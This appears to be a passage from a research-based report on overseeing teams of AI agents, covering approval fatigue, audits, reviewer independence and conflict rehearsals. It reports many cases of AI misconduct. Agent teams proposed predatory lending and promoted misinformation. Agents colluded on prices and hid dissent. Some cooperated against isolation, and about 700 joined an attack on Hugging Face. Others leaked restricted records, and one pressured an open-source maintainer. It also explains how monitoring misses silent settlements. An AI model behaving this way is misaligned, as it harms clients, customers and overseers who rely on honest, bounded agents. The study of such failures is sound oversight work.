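These calculations assume that the operator examines each case properly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. All used agents for work at least weekly, 12 of them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

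Developers did much of the work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, and limited its autonomy, although some accepted the default settings. They also planned with the agent, divided large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves to show what they wanted.

The developers rarely watched their agents during a run. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked usually skimmed it. A few noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work when it went wrong, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they gave the agents small, quick tasks.

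Developers talked most about reviewing the results afterwards. They found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and there was a lot of it. Each time an agent fixed a fault, they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else. Some read every line when the code would become part of a larger system, but let agents run freely on prototypes.

They coped by using four shortcuts. The right-hand column of the table lists what each might miss in a team of agents with conflicting objectives, which the study didn't examine.

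| Shortcut | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of its work | Two sensible plans that are incompatible |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Damage to an objective that the tests don't cover |
| Skimming outputs and summaries | Harm that appears only in another agent's work |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A weak argument about another department's needs |

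One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard such shortcuts as laziness, because no one could check everything and still work at a useful speed. That seems fair, but a shortcut that works for one agent's code may fail when the fault is in how two agents interact.

The sample is small and consists mostly of experienced developers at well-funded companies. The researchers expect less experienced users to have more difficulty. The interviews show which habits exist, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

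### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People can become inattentive even when the task is simpler than settling a conflict between agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that so many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

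A more informative test used dangerous commands. Hyrax, citing Anthropic's figures, writes that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that judges whether a command is dangerous, caught 89%, and its rate didn't fall during the session.

Anthropic published the comparison when it made the classifier the default for several groups of customers, so it had an interest in the result. The classifier's false alarms matter too, because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

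Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that users read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex, but they may also find more to disagree with in a plan. Either way, the difference is another reason to ask users about actions as a group instead of one by one.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, is a related problem that can affect even the first decision of the day. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it when developers worked with unfamiliar material. One developer admitted trusting the model about a code library they had never used. An operator who knows servers but not security could just as readily accept a managing agent's compromise over log storage.

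Better agents may make both problems worse. Data & Society argues that people find it harder to oversee an agent that is nearly always right, because they become complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice.

### Responsibility without power

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

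In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

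Another task involved labelling the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, whereas MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame, and the graph still looks plausible. To catch larger errors, the lead researcher checked that the lines for the left and right legs alternated on the graph, as a fly's legs should when it walks. A check like this takes seconds, but only someone who knows the subject would think of it.

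One person can rarely read everything a team of agents writes. In a test cited by Data & Society, five agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The operator in the fan-out example had only five minutes.

Data & Society concludes that effective oversight has four components:

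- **Knowledge** of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its actions and assumptions as well as its results.
- **Control** over its permissions and the direction of its work.
- **Intervention** in time to stop or correct a failure.

Developers of agents tend to concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button doesn't help much if the operator can't tell when to press it. Data & Society warns that such operators can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The engineer in the cloud service would be in this position if a company made the engineer responsible for oversight, sent five conflicts an hour, and then blamed the engineer for not stopping the deletion of the logs.

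*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a seminar of specialists in law, psychology and computing, takes a similar view. It states that effective oversight requires access to the relevant information, power to affect the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. One speaker at the seminar went further and argued that well-intentioned overseers are effective only if they are also morally responsible. On that view, an overseer with good intentions but no real power isn't to blame for a failure, regardless of their job description.

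The laboratory cases show that such failures occur, but not how often they occur. They also aren't fully independent of the developer interviews, because Samir Passi co-wrote both works.

### Would more reviewers help?

A second operator sharing the five conflicts an hour would cut the average wait from 50 minutes to about 2, but only if each operator could settle any conflict. That is unlikely if one works for finance and the other for security.

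Dividing the agents between operators works less well. If two operators each oversee five agents from a team of ten, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of agents have different operators. For more than half of the possible conflicts, the operators would therefore have to consult each other or find someone with authority over both.

Having two people review the same decision doesn't shorten the queue, but it might catch more mistakes. If each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, two would catch about 25%, and it would take about 15 to match the classifier. These estimates are optimistic, because reviewers who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake. Replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one could help more than adding a second tired one. On Hyrax's figures, one fresh reviewer would catch about 17% of dangerous commands, while two tired ones would catch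 at most about 10% if their mistakes were independent.

The classifier can't replace the operator either. It checks for dangerous commands, so it could miss an agreement to keep logs for less time, which may require only a routine settings change.

Sending the operator fewer conflicts costs less than hiring. If a trade-off rule settled two of the five conflicts each hour, the average wait would fall from 50 minutes to 10. However, the rule would probably settle the easy cases and leave the hard ones. If the remaining three took 15 minutes each on average, the operator would be busy 75% of the time and the average wait would be 45 minutes, only 5 minutes shorter than without the rule.

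## What can go wrong when the agents appear to agree?

An operator with no conflicts to review can't assume that the agents' objectives are compatible. The operator could see no objections and no alarms in any of five situations. The table gives an invented example of each from the cloud service.

| State | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Real compatibility | The cost agent deletes duplicate files that nobody uses | Nobody |
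| A conflict not yet triggered | The cost agent removes spare servers in a quiet month | Operations, on the first busy day |
| A conflict the agents settled privately | The security agent accepts a shorter storage period for logs | Security, when it needs the old logs |
| Agreement on a mistake | All three agents believe the backups work, because they read the same outdated page | The whole company, when it needs a backup |
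| Agreement at an absent party's expense | The agents meet all their targets by giving customers in one small region the slowest servers | Those customers, immediately |

These states can overlap. If the security agent gave up the logs because it wrongly believed the company had copies elsewhere, the agents both settled a conflict privately and agreed on a mistake.

Real compatibility is hard to confirm because it may depend on current conditions. Suppose each server handles 100 requests a second and the cost agent never allows more than 14 servers. The two agents have no reason to conflict until demand exceeds 1,400 requests a second. A company whose demand has never exceeded 1,000 has no record of a conflict, so it has no evidence of how its agents would behave in one.

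Competition for scarce capacity can escalate quickly. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The agents' objectives didn't conflict, and an operator who tested one agent alone might have noticed only that it sent requests too often.

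### Proposals that a single agent might refuse

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, studied agreement that harms people outside the team. They define an AI Organization as a team whose agents have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. They gave the same 12 tasks to such teams and to single agents. In the main experiments, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so differences in results couldn't come from using different models.

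Ten of the tasks were set in a simulated consultancy. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal for the client. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal. Each scenario drew on a real case brought by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wanted to make its consumer lending 25% more profitable within 18 months. The bank mentioned that its most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees.

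In one run, the single agent refused to target these customers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. One of the teams proposed marketing to areas with household incomes below $45,000 and designing the loans around refinancing every 18 months. It also recommended keeping records to defend the bank against regulators. On scales from 1 to 7, the single agent's proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, while the team's scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

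In each of the other two tasks, a software team had to write a program. A managing agent divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's changes. The first program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which the researchers had given false articles higher expected views. The second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

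For the consultancy, seven AI models from different developers graded the proposals. They judged business value by the standards of a consulting competition, and ethics by eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs and based the business scores on article views and treatment costs, and the ethics scores on the share of misinformation and of missed sepsis cases. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with both scored on a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes results for the newer Opus 4.5.

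| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams did better for the client and worse on ethics in all three settings. The differences were largest in the consultancy, at about half the scale.

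One possible explanation is that single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a high ethics score and a low business score. Shen and colleagues therefore removed every refusal and compared the remaining proposals. This reduced the consultancy's ethics gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original scale from 1 to 7, so refusals accounted for only about 22% of it. In a scenario about selling painkillers, for example, the single agents' proposals averaged 5.16 for ethics and the teams' averaged 3.42.

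The researchers also checked whether the AI graders were just rewarding cautious language. They asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out, without telling the raters who had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. Leaving out 14 refusals lowered the single agents' average only to 0.70. The AI graders found a larger gap on the same proposals, 0.42 against 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters weren't ethicists, so their ratings are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

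### How the objections disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why the teams behaved differently. In the consultancy, an objection could disappear in four steps:

1. One agent drafts a proposal, and others raise ethical concerns or refuse to take part.
2. Specialists improve their own parts, such as the financial projections, without considering the proposal as a whole.
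3. The agents still working on the proposal ignore those that objected, and eventually stop emailing them.
4. The agent that writes the final version hears mostly from those that took part, so it is less likely to refuse.

A single agent sees the whole request, whereas a specialist asked only for a cost estimate has little reason to refuse. Some agents in the teams recognised that a suggestion was unethical, but added a caveat and left the suggestion in. A client reading the final proposal would think the team had agreed, not knowing that some agents had objected.

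Deference had a similar effect in the software team. During one news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

In another news task, the single agent and the team ranked articles by opposite principles:

$$\text{single agent: score} = \text{engagement} \times (1 - 0.7 \times \text{misinformation risk})$$

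$$\text{team: score} = 0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

Two equally engaging articles might have misinformation values of 0.9 and 0.1. The single agent's formula multiplies their engagement by 0.37 and 0.93, so the more reliable article ranks higher. If the confidence in both assessments is 0.8, the team's program scores the articles 0.87 and 0.31 and ranks the probably false one first. The team's 50 recommendations contained 88% misinformation and got 4.1 million views, compared with 20% and 2.7 million for the single agent. Both exceeded the required limit of 5% misinformation.

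One member of the team wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote a ranking formula that would have given readers false articles. The formula would make sense in a program that chose articles for fact-checkers to examine, so it may have been a mistake rather than a decision to sacrifice readers for views. Readers would have got the same articles either way, and an operator who checked only the documentation would have seen no disagreement about the goal.

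This explanation is less certain than the scores because it rests on the researchers' interpretation of the messages. Researchers could test it directly by preventing the agents from excluding objectors and measuring whether the ethics scores rose.

### How far the result extends

The gap between teams and single agents varies with the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of both teams and single agents by 0.213, so the gap didn't change. An Opus 4.5 team would still score higher on ethics there than a single Opus 4.1 agent. A company choosing a system may care more about its absolute ethics score than about the gap.

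The older Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap, but two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, did not show the same general pattern. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because a team can also avoid a gap if its members are no better alone or are too disorganised to carry out a harmful plan. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

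Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and lines of communication. They found that the gap depended only weakly on these features.

The researchers built a conflict between business goals and ethics into every task, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams face one. The ethics score measures only compliance with a developer's published rules. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a company can't assume a team will behave as well as its members did when tested alone.

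### Agreements without a negotiation

When agents settle a conflict openly, as in the tournament in Anthropic's migration experiment, they leave messages that an operator can read. But agents may also settle one without sending any messages.

Anthropic tested this in a game based on Bertrand competition, an economic model in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Three to eight agents sold goods in the same market, all paying the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. By the third round, the agents with a private channel had agreed on the minimum prices mentioned earlier. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

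Price matching can keep prices high even if sellers never negotiate a minimum price. If a seller expects its rivals to match any cut before customers can switch, a cut brings no new customers and only reduces the seller's margin.

Anthropic calls the price matching collusion, but matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, so identical prices near the wholesale price would be a sign of competition. Prices far above it would support Anthropic's interpretation, but its post doesn't give the prices that these agents reached.

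Agents inside a company could reach a settlement in a similar way by watching shared settings. The cost agent might learn that the reliability agent reverses any cut below 16 servers, and stop trying to go lower. The nightly dispute would then end at 16 servers, even if the company's trade-off rule favoured 14. Neither agent would have proposed that number, so an operator who searched their messages would find no evidence of a deal.

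Agents can also cooperate when the organisation expected them to work separately. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate tasks often helped one another outside the review process, in 58.8% of the runs in one test, and sometimes harmed an absent team. For the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

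### When all the agents are wrong

Some developers use agreement between agents as a safeguard. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, seeks reliability through redundancy and consensus instead of through better individual agents. This works well if the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that at least three are wrong is

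$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012$$

If five agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. If each agent is still wrong 5% of the time, but all five make the same mistake together in 2% of cases, the majority is wrong in slightly more than 2% of cases, over 17 times as often. Adding more agents that share these mistakes can't bring the rate below 2%.

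Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, because they tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents could write short fiction on any subject, and several, in separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects had similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

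The coincidences in names and titles did no harm, and Anthropic expects agents with different tasks and histories to vary more. But the coincidences suggest that approval from five copies of one model may be worth little more than approval from one copy.

### When one agent knows better

A group can also go wrong even when one of its members has the information it needs. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. Individual agents held the decisive facts for the right one, so the group could succeed only if those agents spoke up and the others took them seriously.

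The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. Even the best of the other models did little better than four agents voting at random, who would succeed in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%, if a tie counts as a failure.

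Anthropic arranged the facts to mislead the group, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary decisions. But similar arrangements could occur by accident, because agents with different jobs read different documents. In the cloud service, all three agents might know that log storage is expensive and that old logs have never revealed an intrusion, while only the security agent has read that the company's insurer requires twelve months of logs. If the security agent mentions this once and the others keep discussing the cost, the group may agree to keep one month of logs.

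Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously could also make them easier for a single liar to deceive. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an agent four sources of information, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't told that any source might be unreliable and had to discover the liar from contradictions. Newer models did better at this.

### Going along with the group

An agent may even start with the right answer and then abandon it. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents 480 scenarios on subjects such as hiring and healthcare privacy. Each agent had to choose whether to proceed with each case, block it or send it for further review. The agents first decided alone, then decided again after reading comments attributed to their peers. These comments hinted at a wrong answer without revealing anyone's vote.

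Accuracy fell with all nine models tested, by 13 to 48 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, fell the most, from 77% to 29%. In 47% of its scenarios, at least three of the four agents were right when they decided alone, but at most one was right after reading the comments. Gemini-3.5-Flash, a newer model, fell from 78% to 61%. It was right 75% of the time after neutral comments, so most of its decline came from the hints rather than from having more to read.

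After reading the hints, agents running Gemini-3.5-Flash also misjudged the majority view of the other three agents in 77% of cases. An agent could therefore give up a correct answer to join a majority that didn't exist. The researchers wrote the hints, so the experiment shows how agents respond to misleading hints but not how often agents produce them.

AI agents may also agree more readily than people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) repeated 100 human group discussions with AI agents, each starting with a human participant's answer. In two comparisons designed to make the scoring fairer, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points in the model's chat mode and about 44 points in its reasoning mode. Their consensus didn't track their accuracy. A manager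 used to human committees might therefore read too much into a unanimous vote by agents.

An agent's stated position may not match its private view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given up a correct answer to join a majority. In three of the four models tested, the agents' original premise was still detectable in that activity, so they may have gone along without being persuaded. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), when one participant kept repeating a false claim, other agents came to accept it privately but usually didn't say so in the discussion. Counting agents' stated positions could therefore make a group seem more united than it is, or hide a mistake that is spreading through it.

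### Is agreement usually harmless?

Trusting agents that appear to agree is probably cheaper than reviewing every agreement. Many agents work on tasks that hardly affect one another, and the earlier test for interrupting a person also favours trust in most cases. Suppose one agreement in 1,000 is harmful, a person would correct 80% of the harmful ones, and each review costs $30. Reviewing every agreement is then worthwhile only if harmful ones cause an average loss of more than $37,500. For most decisions about test servers or small refunds, trusting the agents would be cheaper.

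Cooperation can also produce results that separate agents miss. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, and a separate search by agents working alone found only 12 of those. The two methods were about equally efficient when Anthropic counted only the parts of the code that both had searched. But the agents didn't need to trust one another much, because a missed flaw didn't undermine anyone else's work and a separate agent made the final decision about each finding.

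Evidence from ordinary use is limited but mostly reassuring. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The figure is OpenAI's own, predates the attack on Hugging Face, and covers coding agents in general rather than teams with different objectives. Both this monitoring and Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents counted visible misconduct. Such monitoring could miss a group that settled on 16 servers or overlooked the insurer's requirement, because no single message or action would look improper.

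Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people are satisfied with the deals agents make for them. For a week, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without consulting them during the negotiations. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

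Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which the deals were only simulated. In two of them, each employee had an equal chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

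The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers trading inexpensive items with their colleagues, so the results may not hold in markets with higher stakes. But they show that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agreement was fair, even when everyone affected can see the result.

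Broader research doesn't fill this gap. According to *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), researchers evaluate teams of AI agents almost entirely by their outputs, which leaves much of the coordination behind those outputs unexamined. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 200 test tasks, in which about 37% of the failures came from problems between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that one agent didn't pass on. That percentage describes known failures in tests, so it doesn't show how often agreements do harm in ordinary use. The one-in-1,000 figure in the calculation above is therefore an assumption. A company can't replace it by counting complaints, because customers with the slowest servers, for example, may never learn that other regions get a faster service.

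## What oversight is needed when no conflict is apparent?

Operators need scheduled checks even when no agent objects and no alarm sounds. A minimum programme has five parts, each suited to a different way conflict can go unnoticed.

| Part | What it can reveal | Example from the cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Map of shared resources and objectives | A conflict that hasn't started yet | Cost and reliability will conflict when demand exceeds 1,400 requests a second |
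| Outcome measures that no agent is responsible for | A shared mistake, or harm that adds up across agents | A test shows that the backups don't work |
| Checks on behalf of absent parties | An agreement at someone else's expense | One region has the slowest servers |
| Random audits | A private settlement | The security agent gave up eleven months of logs |
| Rehearsals with a planted conflict | How the agents and the operator would handle a conflict | The agents settle a dispute in a test copy without telling anyone |

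### A map that looks ahead

For each shared resource, the map lists the agents that use it, the objectives it affects and the person with authority over it. It should also state when currently compatible objectives would start to conflict. If demand on the cloud service is now 1,000 requests a second and grows by 5% a month, it will pass 1,400 in about seven months, so finance and operations have that long to agree on a trade-off rule.

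A map of the links between agents, tools and documents can also reduce how much an auditor has to read, though even a good map can't reveal a hidden conflict. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated office work by teams of AI agents and had another AI model audit the records. With a graph of these links, the auditor read 21.9% less text and still found all 44 failures the researchers had planted.

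### Outcomes that no agent is responsible for

In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, five customer service agents could each pay compensation to the same customer. Each agent had its own limit, and the company also capped the customer's total. Payments within the individual limits could together exceed the cap, and the agents broke it in 47 of 60 runs. Under more pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked earlier payments less often.

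An operator who checked each payment against the paying agent's limit could miss this, but adding up the payments to each customer would reveal it immediately. The company in the cloud service could track total spending and the share of customers who get an answer in time. Someone other than the agents should take these measurements.

Other measures test a belief that all the agents share. If the agents all read the same outdated page and concluded that the backups work, asking them again won't help. Restoring a backup every month would expose the mistake, because the test doesn't depend on that page. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends periodic checks like this against an outside reference.

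Some harm takes too long to show up in ordinary measures. Losing old logs, for example, has no effect until an intruder returns. The company could detect the loss sooner by asking the security department each quarter to trace a simulated intrusion from six months earlier. The exercise would fail if the logs were gone.

### Checks on behalf of absent parties

The simplest check is to break down each outcome by the groups it affects, such as the customers in each region. Someone also has to be responsible for those groups' interests and have the authority to question a settlement that all the agents accept.

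People should also be able to request a review. At the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, one speaker argued that users often find harms that formal audits miss, particularly harms to marginalised communities. But people can complain only about what they notice. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an agent asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of someone entitled to only part of it. The agents disclosed restricted information in 70 of 90 runs. In the 30 runs about personnel records, they disclosed performance ratings 21 times. Nobody told the employees concerned, so they would have had no reason to complain.

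The specialist agent could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. A check on the employees' behalf would trace each restricted item from its source to everyone who received it. The researchers changed the system to include the person's permissions with the request. In 20 new runs, the agents then answered every request without disclosing anything restricted.

### What a clean audit means

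In a random audit, a reviewer examines a random sample of all the agents' interactions, including uneventful ones. An interaction might be one exchange of messages or one change to a shared setting. The reviewer checks whether an agent abandoned an instruction, who was worse off as a result, and whether the agents' assumptions were true.

Suppose the reviewer examines 300 interactions and finds no problem. If a share $p$ of all interactions are problems, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p = 1\%$ the chance is about 5%, so a true rate much above 1% is unlikely, but a rate of 1% is still possible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a quick version of this calculation to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After $n$ cases with no complications, where $n$ is more than 30:

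$$\text{95\% upper bound} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 300$ interactions, the bound is 1%, or 100 problems per 10,000 interactions. If the reviewer recognises only a share $d$ of the problems, the bound rises to about $3/(n \times d)$.

| Share of problems the reviewer recognises | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews | Problems in 10,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 2% | 200 |
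| 41% | 2.4% | 240 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 740 |

The last two rows use detection rates measured on other tasks. Ma and colleagues gave four AI models the same audit instructions, and the weakest found 18 of the 44 planted failures, or 41%. The 13.6% rate is the share of dangerous commands that human testers caught in Anthropic's comparison. A company can measure its own reviewers' rate by adding known problems to the sample without telling the reviewers which ones were added.

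Requiring evidence for each finding also helps. Ma and colleagues' auditor cited real steps in the record for 80 of its 81 findings when it had to cite the steps that showed a failure, but for only 42 of 87 when it could report in any form. A real citation lets a person check a finding quickly, though the finding may still be wrong.

Random audits are an expensive way to show that a problem is very rare. To bring the upper bound on the problem's rate down to one in 1,000, a company would need 3,000 reviews that found no problem, which would cost $90,000 at $30 each. If reviewers recognised only half of the problems, it would need twice as many.

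Random samples also tend to miss rare, severe cases. Suppose the cloud service has 10,000 interactions a month and five of them permanently delete data. A random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including any of the five. The company should therefore also select cases by their stakes. Reviewing all five deletions would cost $150. *BRA-Audit* (2026) similarly proposes using cumulative exposure to choose where to audit a team of agents.

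Sampling by stakes can't replace random sampling, because somebody has to recognise the stakes first. For example, the change that shortened log storage to 30 days looked like routine maintenance. The two samples also need separate records, since the $3/n$ rule applies only to the random one.

### Reviewers that make different mistakes

A company that can't afford enough human reviewers may use AI models to review the agents. Anderson recommends using a different model from the one being monitored, ideally from a different family (a family is usually one developer's models). Some evidence supports this. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that models from four older families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

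But models from different families often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and estimated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With $k = 9$ and $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, the nine models equal 2.18 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could never raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. The test used short language questions rather than audits of agents, so the exact figure may not carry over.

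Model family is also an unreliable guide to which models will make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that a difference in family alone didn't consistently lead to different errors.

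A company can plant known problems to measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap. Suppose it plants 100 problems and each reviewer misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only about four of the same problems. If they share 16 misses, the second reviewer catches just four problems that the first one missed.

The material an AI reviewer reads may matter more than which model does the reviewing. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a system in which an unsafe action went ahead only if two AI checks both approved it. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe action.

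| | Both checks use the same data source | The checks use independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped far more than changing the model. The benefit was greatest when the shared source was out of date and much smaller when every source was faulty. In the cloud service, the reviewer should therefore read the insurance policy itself instead of the agents' summary of it.

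*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent then created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was none. The agents ran on different models, but they all relied on the same file. A record of which agent created the file and from what might have helped more than another model's opinion.

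A reviewer also needs a written statement of what the company wants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without one, even a reviewer from a different model family can only compare code with code. It can't notice that the agents dropped a requirement it never saw.

The reviewer has to be capable too. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the strongest reviewers from other model families scored about 32% on a measure that combines finding real faults with avoiding false ones. The weakest scored 24% to 27%, no better than the study's baseline. The reviewer's own training caused 9.4% of the false alarms, often by leading it to claim that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

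A reviewer should not depend on the people whose agents it reviews. Ma and colleagues had an AI reviewer investigate an incident after someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The reviewer endorsed the claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer. It also opened fewer records when the vice president made the claim. If the finance department controls the model that audits the cost agent, the audit may have a similar weakness.

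### How to rehearse a conflict

A rehearsal tests what the agents and the operator do when objectives really are incompatible. Anthropic's migration experiment offers a template, with separate machines, contradictory instructions and a record of how and when each dispute ended. A company could adapt it as follows:

1. Copy the system into an isolated environment, with invented customer data and no credentials that work elsewhere. It should also have no route to the internet. Anderson reports that, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project in an attempted attack.
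2. Give two agents incompatible objectives in ordinary wording. For example, the security agent must keep twelve months of logs, which cost about $980 a month, while the cost agent must hold log storage below $500.
3. Run the agents with a normal workload and the usual operator, who knows that rehearsals happen but not when.
4. Record what the agents and the operator do, and when.
5. Repeat the exercise, then try a different conflict.

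| What to record | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
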